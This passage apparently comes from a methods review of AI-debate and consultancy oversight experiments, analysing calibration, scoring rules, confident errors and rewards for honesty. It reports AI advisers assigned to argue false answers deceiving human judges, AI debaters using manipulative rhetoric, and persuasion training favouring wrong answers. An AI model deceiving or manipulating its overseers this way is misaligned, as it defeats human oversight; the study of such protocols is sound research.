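log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability of the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty for length doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the rule remains proper. Its purpose was to stop judges from prolonging a session until the experts had revealed most of the story. Michael and colleagues set it at 0.05 after pilot sessions, reasoning that a judge at 90% would still gain by continuing if another round raised confidence by two points. Many judges stopped too early anyway, perhaps because the time and effort of another round were a cost in themselves.

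The average score combines the quality of the final probabilities with the length of the session. Adding back 0.05 for each round gives an approximate log score.

| Condition | Average score | Average rounds | Approximate score without penalty | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | 2.7 | −0.76 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | 4.0 | −1.04 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | −1.20 | 3.8 | −1.01 | 0.16 |
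| AI consultancy | −1.16 | 4.2 | −0.95 | 0.17 |

If *t* excludes the first round, every figure without the penalty is 0.05 lower. The estimate for human debate is consistent with another of the study's measures. Judges in those debates gained an average of 0.09 bits per round, so 2.7 rounds would raise a starting score of −1 to about −0.76.

Human debate scored 0.35 bits higher than human consultancy. About 0.07 bits of that came from shorter sessions and 0.28 from better final probabilities. Debate did better on accuracy, log score and ECE.

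In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time, yet their average score was below the −1 they would have earned by saying 50% at the start and leaving. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the length penalty, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the score is still about −1.04 without the penalty. The judges must also have been confidently wrong too often. A judge with 74% accuracy who always reports 92% confidence would also score about −1.04 before the penalty, while one who always reports 74% would score −0.83.

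Even the debate judges would have improved their average score from −0.76 to about −0.63 by stating 84%, their average accuracy, every time. They couldn't have known their average accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how much overconfidence lowered their scores. In all four conditions, judges who gave an answer 90% or more were right less often than they claimed. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

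The gap in log scores is also less certain than it looks. If every judge within a condition had stated the same confidence, the standard errors would be about 0.13 for debate and 0.16 for consultancy, and the difference of 0.28 would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. This calculation is rough because judges' confidence did vary, but it suggests that the log scores support the accuracy result without making it much more certain.

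### How much calibration error is due to chance?

Chance inflates ECE but not the proper scores, so even a perfectly calibrated judge will usually have an ECE above zero. If 20 verdicts at 75% confidence are each right with probability 75%, the number of right verdicts will usually differ from 15. ECE counts a difference in either direction as error, so these chance gaps add up. Splitting the Brier score has the same problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a split calculated from a finite sample overestimates how well a forecaster would do after recalibration, so miscalibration and discrimination both look larger than they are.

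The size of the effect can be estimated for the study by Michael and colleagues. In a bin with *n* verdicts and true accuracy *a*, the average gap between observed and true accuracy due to chance is about 0.8 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*). Confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, which gives five ten-point bins. For the 154 human debates, suppose that half the verdicts were in the top bin, a fifth in the next and a tenth in each of the others, which fits an accuracy of 84%. A perfectly calibrated judge would then show an ECE of about 0.05. If the verdicts in the 96 human consultancies were spread evenly over the bins, which fits an accuracy near 75%, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated judge would be about 0.07.

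The observed values of 0.11 and 0.17 are well above these levels, so judges in both conditions were probably miscalibrated. But about 0.02 of the 0.06 difference could come from the smaller sample and the different spread of confidence. Subtracting the chance level from ECE corrects for chance only approximately, because real and random gaps partly cancel. It is safer to simulate a calibrated judge with the study's own confidence reports and compare the simulated ECE with the observed value.

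The same study shows that a low ECE doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight. When Michael and colleagues used the probabilities from every turn instead of just the last, AI debate had the lowest ECE of the four conditions. They suspect this was because many of its judges were still at 50–60% confidence, where calibration was better than elsewhere. Judges who have learned little and report low confidence are well calibrated, but they provide little oversight.

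### When higher accuracy comes with a worse Brier score

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the group that read an argument for each answer was slightly more accurate than the other group (73% against 69%) but had a worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329). The difference in Brier scores was statistically significant (p = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.080), while the planned test found no significant difference in accuracy.

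These Brier scores are on a different scale from the one where a coin flip scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both answers instead of using one. With two answers the gaps are equal, so the total is twice as large and a coin flip scores 0.5. Judging by the size of their scores, Recchia and colleagues must have used this version. On the single-gap scale, a group with 73% accuracy that was completely certain of every verdict would score 0.27, so participants could have reached 0.376 only by being much more confident when wrong than when right. Halving the reported figures gives 0.188 with the arguments and 0.165 without, both better than the 0.25 of a coin flip.

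Recchia and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that the groups had similar accuracy, but the group without arguments was more confident in the model's answers and typically deferred to it, and the model was usually right. Judges who confidently defer to a reliable adviser assign high probability to many correct answers. Recchia and colleagues add that the difference might not appear in other settings. If the adviser were right only half the time, the same confidence would score poorly.

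That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. Someone who always defers to a 75% accurate model and always states the same confidence can't score below 0.1875 on the single-gap scale, or 0.375 on the two-answer scale the researchers used. The group without arguments scored 0.329 with an accuracy of only 69%, so its members must have been less confident, on average, when they were wrong. The scoring may explain part of this, because the researchers counted a final probability of exactly 50% as a wrong answer. A participant who stayed at 50% got no credit for accuracy but a penalty of only 0.5 on the two-answer Brier score.

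The arguments may well have made people more cautious. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer during the conversation, with an average change in log-odds of 1.07 compared with 1.60 for the others. Caution helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, and in this experiment the model was right three times out of four. So the worse Brier score doesn't show that the arguments damaged people's judgment, because the score, like overall accuracy, depends on how reliable the model was.

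Recchia and colleagues also compared how much the log-odds of the correct answer rose in each group, and found no significant difference (p = 0.38). Data from the same 192 people therefore provide either evidence against the arguments or no clear evidence either way, depending on the outcome measure.

Recchia and colleagues based two of their three planned hypotheses on log-odds for their main experiment, in which freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online. The group with research guidance had a mean of 1.15, and the group without it had a mean of 1.31 (p = 0.13). A more detailed planned model, which accounted for differences between people and questions, found that the guided group improved significantly less (p = 0.010). Because log-odds reward exaggeration, this doesn't establish that guidance made people worse judges. The guided and unguided groups were 73% and 74% accurate, and judges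 with those accuracies would get the same means by always stating about 92% and 94% confidence, respectively. The guided group may just have been slightly less overconfident. Calculating a Brier or log score from the same data would help determine whether guidance made their judgments worse.

### Getting honest probabilities from people

A proper scoring rule guarantees honest confidence reports only from a judge who wants the best expected score and understands how to get it. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of score, and ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. The screen showed judges the score they would receive if each answer were correct, and they learned the right answer after each session. A leaderboard creates a slightly different incentive from the score itself, since a judge who cares only about coming first may gain by gambling on extreme probabilities.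 Averaging over many sessions makes that strategy less attractive.

Recchia and colleagues did not pay participants for giving accurate probabilities. In the first experiment, participants received a flat fee, plus a bonus if another AI system could improve its accuracy by imitating their conversations, but nobody qualified for the bonus. In the second part of the main experiment, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer. This encourages people to choose the right side of 50%, but a correct answer at 51% pays as much as one at 99%. Participants therefore had no financial reason either to misstate their confidence or to think carefully about it.

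Explaining the payments under a proper scoring rule can make people's reports less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each participant the probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example 80%, and asked them to report that probability on a slider. Since participants already knew the answer, any other report was a distortion.

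The payment was a chance to win $8, set by a version of the Brier score. Reporting a probability *q* that the urn was red gave a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning if it was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. Economists favour this lottery because honesty maximises the chance of winning however much a person dislikes risk. When the true probability is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% of the time if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The false report lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point, worth eight cents, and makes winning much more likely if the urn is blue.

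Many participants chose the protection. When the screen showed the chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when participants knew only that honest reporting gave them the best chance. For probabilities other than 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. When the chances were shown, the false reports tended towards 50%. In another group, participants saw the chances they had earned only after each round, and the share of false reports rose from 21.7% to 34.2% over the session.

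A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and found the same lean towards 50%. This supports the calculations but doesn't show that the effect would appear with new participants. The original experiment also doesn't show that payment itself does harm, because every group could win the same prize under the same rule, and the groups differed in how much of the numbers they saw.

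It is less clear whether payment is worth the trouble. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper incentives produced better reports than no incentives. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment rules online with simply asking people for their beliefs. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the complex rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. In an online experiment with a few questions per person, clearly asking for honest probabilities may work about as well as using a payment formula.

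Michael and colleagues showed judges their possible scores in much the way that Danz and colleagues found harmful. The judges' underconfidence below 90% in human debate is consistent with a pull towards 50%, but their overconfidence above 90% is not. The study also differed from Danz and colleagues' in using a log score, hourly pay and experienced participants. The display may have affected the judges' probabilities, but by an unknown amount. If two protocols use the same display, much of the distortion should affect both, though it will be larger for the protocol that leaves judges further from 50%.

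Researchers also have to decide how to score extreme reports. A judge who says 100% and is wrong has a log score of minus infinity, and one such session makes the average minus infinity too. Recchia and colleagues treated anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99% when they calculated log-odds. The choice of limits is arbitrary but can change the results a lot. For a judge who always says 100% and is right 75% of the time, limits of 1% and 99% give a log score of −1.67 and a mean log-odds of 2.30. Limits of 0.1% and 99.9% lower the log score to −2.49 but raise the mean log-odds to 3.45. The Brier score needs no limits and is 0.25 for this judge, the same as for one who always says 50%. A slider that stops at 1% and 99% avoids the problem, as long as participants know about the limits before they answer.

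Training can show whether people understand the scale. Before the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants practised dividing a coloured bar between two answers. One exercise described a bag with eight balls marked A and two marked B, so the correct report was 80% for A. Scoring a few questions like this and keeping the results with the data would show how far each judge's stated probabilities differ from the probabilities they were given.

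## Do judges stay confident when they have been misled?

A judge's mistake is easier to catch when the judge reports low confidence. For example, if an organisation asks experts to recheck only verdicts given with less than 80% confidence, they will review a wrong verdict given at 55% but not one given at 95%.

A judge's confidence can also matter in training. Recchia and colleagues explain that in Fabien Roger's original version of open consultancy, the adviser's reward is the probability that the judge gives to its answer. A false answer that the judge believes at 95% earns 0.95, the same as a true answer believed at 95%, while a false answer believed at 55% earns 0.55. If training uses only the judge's choice, both mistakes earn the same reward, and the confident one does more harm only when it leads people to skip further checks.

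### Three measures of confident error

The simplest measure is *mean confidence on wrong verdicts*. Researchers take the verdicts that turned out wrong and average the confidence judges gave them.

The *rate of high-confidence errors* is the share of all verdicts, including correct and low-confidence ones, that are wrong and made with confidence at or above some threshold.

*Selective accuracy* is accuracy among the verdicts that pass the threshold, and *coverage* is the share of verdicts that pass. Suppose judges give 100 verdicts and get 75 right. Forty of the verdicts are at 80% confidence or more, and 34 of those are right. Coverage is 40%, selective accuracy is 85%, and the rate of high-confidence errors is 6%. The three figures are linked:

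high-confidence error rate = coverage × (1 − selective accuracy)

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, selective accuracy would stay near 75% at every threshold. None of these figures means much alone. A protocol could reach 95% selective accuracy with 5% coverage, which would leave experts to recheck nearly every case. Judges who are never highly confident make no high-confidence errors.

### What one-sided advice does to confidence

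*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on COVID-19, a subject people already had opinions about. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant over three rounds. Judges gave a true-or-false verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

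Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final Brier scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 people would have received by always answering 50%.

Lower accuracy explains only about 0.03 of that 0.104 gap. A judge who is right 60.0% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.240, and one who is right 70.1% of the time and always states 70.1% scores 0.210. The remaining 0.07 or so must come from how judges used the confidence scale. The consultancy score matches being right 60% of the time and always claiming to be 91% sure, and the debate score matches being right 70% of the time and always claiming 85%. These figures are imperfect because the Brier score treats every rating as a probability, and some judges gave ratings below 40, which can't be probabilities for an answer they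 had chosen over its only alternative.

Most consultancy errors came from sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The study's breakdown implies that accuracy fell from 61% to 37% in those 230 sessions and rose from 62% to 84% in the other 218. Only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it.

Among judges with mainstream views who held the wrong answer throughout, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0 points and debate by 9.9 (p < 0.05). This seems to be direct evidence that one-sided advice entrenches mistakes, although the comparison has a weakness, discussed below.

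The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had similar results with newer AI systems and less familiar topics. Judges rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). In three conditions they saw a debate or a consultancy. In two others they read a debate and then discussed it, either with other participants or with two AI models.

| Stage | People | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after |
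|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |
| Discussion among people after a debate | 127 | 63.0% → 62.2% | 65.8 → 71.1 |
| Discussion with AI models after a debate | 105 | 54.3% → 57.1% | 71.1 → 76.1 |

Among the first three conditions, consultancy produced the largest rise in confidence and the only fall in accuracy. Under consultancy, 22.5% of judges went from right to wrong and 20.0% from wrong to right, compared with 4.3% and 20.7% under debate. Discussing a debate afterwards also raised confidence by about five points, without a significant change in accuracy.

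The table shows that confidence sometimes rises when accuracy doesn't. But a mean confidence of 73 and an accuracy of 49% don't amount to 24 points of overconfidence, because the rating scale has no fixed meaning.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the freelancers stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching online. Between the second and third reports, their average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose whether the answer was right or wrong.

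The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far people moved in total, from the first report to the last. Let *c* be the average change in log-odds towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, and *d* the change when it was wrong. In the group without research guidance, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average, and the difference between *c* and *d* was 0.72. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and movement towards a wrong answer counts against the correct one, so

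0.75*c* − 0.25*d* = 1.17 and *c* − *d* = 0.72

which gives *c* = 1.98 and *d* = 1.26. A person who started at 50% would end at about 88% for GPT-4's right answers and 78% for its wrong ones. People could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still moved a long way towards the falsehoods.

The same calculation for the group with AI-written research guidance gives about 1.75 and 1.25. Guidance therefore made people less sure of GPT-4's right answers but did not change their trust in its wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues report the same pattern from their own model (p = 0.028).

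They attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants' written explanations support this. Several treated finding no contradiction as confirmation, and one who was stuck on a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Someone can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Suppose 75 of 100 GPT-4 answers are right, and research exposes 30% of the errors without ever casting doubt on a right answer. Research then exposes 7.5 of the 25 wrong answers, so 75 of the remaining 92.5, or 81%, are right. Someone who finds no contradiction should therefore raise their confidence from 75% to 81%, even if the answer happens to be wrong.

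But the average over all the wrong answers should still fall. In this example, confidence drops to zero on 7.5 of them and rises to 81% on the other 17.5, for an average of 57%, down from 75%. In general, if someone weighs evidence correctly, their expected log-odds for a false claim can't rise as evidence comes in, whatever they believed at the start. If confidence in wrong answers rises on average across many questions, then people gave supporting evidence too much weight or failed to allow for how they had searched. The main reservation is that GPT-4 got only twelve questions wrong, and the online material about those twelve may have been unusually misleading.

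### Can researchers set the hesitant verdicts aside?

Even overconfident judges could be useful if their most confident verdicts were mostly right. Early evidence from Khan and colleagues in 2024 was encouraging. They trained 30 people to judge arguments about stories they couldn't read, and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and gave the best explanations. The judges stated confidence between 5% and 95%. When they read debates without taking part, their verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

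Accuracy across all debates was about 88%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Judges in these debates tended to be underconfident. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled people much more effectively. Debate had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every threshold.

The conditions were favourable because the software verified quotations from the story, the judges had passed a selection process, and the debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that often chose poor quotes. Two studies from October 2026 used ordinary online participants and newer models, and came to opposite conclusions.

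Carro and colleagues pooled their debate judges with the people who read a debate before discussing it. Accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among those with confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among the 27.6% with confidence of at least 85. They concluded that confidence after a debate is a meaningful sign of correctness.

The percentages fit a pool of 217 judgments, in which 45 of the 60 above the highest confidence threshold (75%) were correct, compared with 88 of the 157 below it (56%). A standard test on those counts gives p = 0.01, so the confident judgments probably are more accurate. How much more is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 63% to 84%.

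The same study also weighted judges' votes by confidence, but the evidence that this helped is less convincing than it looks. Carro and colleagues formed 72 artificial groups of three judges who had read the same debate. Majority voting gave the right answer in 62.5% of groups and confidence-weighted voting in 65.3%, the best result of any protocol for human judges. The difference is only two groups, and weighted voting was already two groups ahead of majority voting before the judges read the debate.

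Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could win a debate regardless of the truth. They had AI debaters argue over four short detective stories with known culprits, accusing either the culprit or an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used a manipulative style, for 68 debates in all. The four styles were needless length, technical-sounding jargon, fallacious reasoning, and anchoring, which here meant building the argument around facts from the opening speech. The manipulative side was the truthful one about half the time. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and said who they thought the culprit was.

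When the first speaker used one of these styles, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Liu and colleagues report half of this 17.2-point difference, 8.6 points, as the shift towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). But the first speaker won 70.8% of plain debates, more than when either speaker used a manipulative style, although only 72 people judged the plain debates. None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself.

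Judge accuracy would not have shown any of this. It was about 51% in the plain debates and about 52% in the manipulated ones, because the rhetoric raised accuracy in half the debates and lowered it in the other half.

Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of those 107 had named the culprit. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated speaker, with 19% higher odds for each extra point of confidence (p = 0.048).

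| Study | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy, all verdicts | Selective accuracy | High-confidence errors, share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 75% | 65% | 88% | 94% | 4% |
| Carro and colleagues | 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 out of 7 | 29.0% | about 52% | below 50% | over 14% |

### Why do the two recent studies disagree?

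The difference in scales explains little. Both studies asked judges for ratings rather than probabilities, even though Carro and colleagues used a 0–100 scale. Selective accuracy depends only on which judges count as most confident, and the two studies' thresholds happen to select nearly the same share of judges, 27.6% and 29.0%.

Small samples alone don't explain the gap either. "Fewer than half" of the 107 confident judges in the detective study were right, which means at most 53 were. Even with 53, the confidence interval would reach only about 59%, which is below the 63% at the bottom of the other study's interval. Confidence was uninformative in the detective study, but the result gives no reason to think that confident judges did worse than the rest. With so few of them, an accuracy slightly under 50% is indistinguishable from the 52% for all judges.

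Manipulation is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so their debates were more misleading than a random sample. Judges who follow the manipulated side are right half the time, however sure they feel, which pulls selective accuracy towards 50%. But the manipulation didn't make people more confident. The share giving a 6 or 7 was 29% in both the manipulated and the plain debates. An 8.6-point shift also seems too small to eliminate a signal as strong as the other study's.

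The choice of stories probably matters more. Among the 242 people whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% on one story, 66% on another, 51% on a third and 29% on the last, where most people accused an innocent suspect. The researchers had paired the culprit with the innocent person whom readers of the original puzzle most suspected, so the wrong answer was often the tempting one. A judge can then feel sure because the evidence seems to point clearly to the wrong person. If confident judges were even slightly overrepresented on the hardest story, their accuracy would fall below 50% even if confidence were not misleading in general.

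Four stories are also too few to separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the two easier stories and second in the two harder ones, so the difference could come from the stories alone.

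The truthful debater could also make different kinds of arguments in the two tasks. Liu and colleagues barred both sides from inventing facts, so their debates were about what true facts implied. In the other study, a debater assigned the false side sometimes had to deny well-documented events. In one debate, one side named the Concorde and the date it entered service, while the other maintained that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. A judge who remembers the Concorde has a good reason to feel confident. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits both results and suggests that confidence is a useful filter when judges can check something for themselves. Reporting selective accuracy separately for each story and topic would be a simple first test.

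### Why comparing confidence on errors can mislead

Researchers might test whether debate makes judges less sure of their mistakes by comparing mean confidence on wrong verdicts between debate and consultancy. This isn't a randomised comparison, even if they assigned judges to the two protocols at random. Each protocol affects which verdicts are wrong, so the wrong verdicts may not be comparable even though the groups of judges are.

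Suppose an adviser argues for a false answer in 200 sessions. A critic comments on the advice in 100 of them, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Adviser only | Adviser and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the falsehood at 60% confidence | 20 | 0 |
| Judge accepts it confidently | 20, at 90% | 15, at 85% |
| Judge rejects it, giving it a 20% chance | 60 | 85 |
| Mean confidence on wrong verdicts | 75% | 85% |
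| High-confidence errors (80% or more) | 20% | 15% |
| Mean probability given to the falsehood | 42% | 30% |

The critic corrects every hesitant judge and a quarter of the confident ones, and makes the remaining fifteen less sure of themselves. Yet mean confidence on wrong verdicts rises by ten points, because the average no longer includes hesitant errors. Conversely, a protocol that confuses people will add hesitant errors, which lowers the mean and makes the protocol look safer.

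This weakness affects Rahman and colleagues' comparison among judges who stayed wrong, though it may be mild here. In their transition figures, about 20% of mainstream judges' debate sessions and 21% of their consultancy sessions began and ended with the wrong answer, so neither protocol removed many more errors from the group than the other. But groups of equal size can still contain different people and different claims. The difference between 20.0 and 9.9 points is suggestive, but the Brier scores are firmer evidence because they count every session.

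Selective accuracy has a related problem, because the protocol affects how many verdicts pass a fixed confidence threshold. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised mean confidence by 16 points and debate by 10, so a threshold of 75 would select different kinds of verdicts under each. Comparing the protocols at equal coverage, such as on the most confident 30% of verdicts in each, removes the effect of a general rise in confidence.

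### How to measure confidence in a falsehood fairly

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding which sessions count before the judge responds. They can randomly assign the adviser to argue for the true or the false answer, then include every session with a false argument, even those in which the judge rejected it. The outcome is the average probability that judges give to the false answer. In the example above, it falls from 42% to 30%, which correctly indicates that the critic helps. The rate of high-confidence errors also works, as long as it is calculated over every assigned session.

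Recchia and colleagues avoid this problem in a similar way. They split the questions by whether GPT-4 was wrong, not by whether the participant was, and GPT-4's answers were fixed before anyone saw them. Guided and unguided participants faced the same twelve wrong answers, so the comparison between them is fair. But it still can't separate the effect of a false argument from the difficulty of those questions. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning the false argument, or by running every consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, as Khan and colleagues did.

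Debate needs a different version, because every debate already contains a false argument. Researchers can instead randomise which side gets an advantage, such as a stronger debater or a manipulative style. Liu and colleagues came close to this with a schedule that gave each side the manipulative style equally often, which they used to compare verdicts. If judges stated a probability for each suspect instead of a rating from one to seven, the same design could show how much more confidence they place in a falsehood when the false side has the advantage.

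Such a study has to be fairly large, because confident errors are uncommon. The 7% rate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues corresponds to about 15 people. Researchers would need about 300 independent sessions under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 14% to 7%, which is roughly the difference between the two recent studies. They would need more if the same judges or stories appear repeatedly.

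## What do win rates and rewards for honesty add?

Accuracy and confidence scores describe the judge. Researchers can use the same sessions to measure how often debaters win and how much they gain by arguing for the truth. These measures matter when developers plan to train an AI on the judge's verdicts, because the AI will learn to argue in whatever way wins.

### Three quantities called "win rate"

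Researchers use "win rate" to mean how often the honest side wins, how often a particular debater wins whichever side it argues, or how often a lone adviser persuades the judge.

In a debate between one true and one false answer, the honest side wins exactly when the verdict is right, so its win rate equals judge accuracy. In consultancy the two differ, because half the sessions have no honest side.

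A particular debater's win rate is different again. Suppose debater X wins 90% of debates when arguing for the truth and 30% when arguing for a falsehood, while debater Y wins 70% and 50%. If each argues both sides equally often, both have a win rate of 60%. But judges are right in 80% of X's debates and only 60% of Y's. Let *t* be the share of debates a debater wins with the true answer and *f* the share it wins with the false one. Then

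win rate = (*t* + *f*) / 2

judge accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2

Additional wins always raise the win rate, but they raise accuracy only when they come from arguing for the truth, and lower it when they come from arguing for falsehoods. The same equations hold for a lone adviser who argues each side equally often.

In the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was a much worse liar than the human consultants. It deceived judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for the humans.

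| Consultant | Persuades judge when honest | Persuades judge when dishonest | Consultant's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | about 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | about 44% | 80% |

The 88% and both win rates are based on an assumed even split between honest and dishonest sessions. The human consultants won more often than GPT-4, but their judges were right less often. The samples are small, so the difference in accuracy between human and AI consultancy could easily be due to chance. With about 48 dishonest human sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% runs from roughly 26% to 54%.

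The judges' mistakes suggest why skill might hurt in consultancy and help in debate. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would make that evidence harder to get. In 46% of the mistakes in human debate, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A better debater would do this less often, but a better opponent would also lie more convincingly, so the net effect needs testing.

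### Does accuracy rise when debaters get better at winning?

One big advantage of a debater's win rate over judge accuracy is that researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answers. If accuracy reliably rose with win rate, developers could train models to win debates on questions nobody can settle and expect more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with win rate, using questions whose answers they knew.

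They first measured how persuasive each debater was. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so every pair of debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then converted the win rates into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that allows comparisons between players who have never met. A debater rated *E₁* should beat one rated *E₂* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E₂* − *E₁*) / 400))

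Each debater received an overall rating, which required no answer key, and separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. A lead of 100 rating points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. When a model debates a copy of itself, its overall win rate is always 50%, but the gap between its ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer predicts how often the judge will be right. A gap of 200 points implies 76% accuracy.

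The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. To make some debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several versions of each argument and another model pick the most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive.

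Consultants showed the opposite trend. Judge accuracy fell as the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The debate result is encouraging, but the 20 debaters were built from only four models, so they are not independent tests. The underlying model was also the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. A more capable model may both win more debates and find better evidence for the truth, so the pressure to win may not have caused the improvement. Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training raised judge accuracy by four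 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

### How much does a protocol reward honesty?

Michael and colleagues gave each debater a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to that debater's answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned this kind of score into a measure of the protocol. Their *agent score difference*, or ASD, is how much more an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

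ASD = ln *p_T* − ln *p_F*

Here *p_T* is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p_F* is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If a judge gives probability 0.8 to a truthful AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

The two probabilities add up to more than one because they come from different runs. In one run, the AI argues for the truth, and the judge finally assigns 80% to the true answer and 20% to the false one. In the other, the AI argues for the falsehood, and the judge finally assigns 60% to the false answer and 40% to the true one. The AI's incentive depends on how its rewards in the two runs would compare.

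ASD and accuracy can give sharply different results. The table assumes a single adviser who argues for each answer equally often, and judges who respond the same way to every question.

| Judge | *p_T* | *p_F* | Accuracy | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards every adviser, but more towards honest ones | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.29 |
| Barely prefers the truth each time | 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.04 |
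| Believes every adviser completely | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The judge in the top row always sides with the adviser, so accuracy is no better than chance, yet honesty is still rewarded. The judge in the middle row is always right but gives the AI almost no reason to be honest. The judge in the bottom row, who behaves like the one in OpenTrust, gives it no reason to be honest.

ASD is equivalent to a score for the judge only when two identical debaters write their arguments simultaneously. Swapping their sides then leaves the transcript unchanged because the case for each answer stays the same, so *p_F* equals 1 − *p_T* and ASD becomes the log-odds of the true answer. If one debater is more skilled, or one replies to the other, swapping sides changes what the judge reads.

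Because log-odds reward exaggerated confidence, a protocol can raise ASD just by making a mostly accurate judge state more extreme probabilities. This increases the AI's reward for honesty without making the judge better informed.

### A test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The debaters and advisers were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator.

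They replaced the logarithm with a Brier score to avoid infinite values, so their results are on a different scale from the 0.29 in the example. Their formula for this version simplifies to 2(*p_T* − *p_F*), which gives 0.4 for the example and 2 for a perfect protocol.

| Protocol | ASD, Brier version |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument from one AI, without conversation | 1.23 |
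| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

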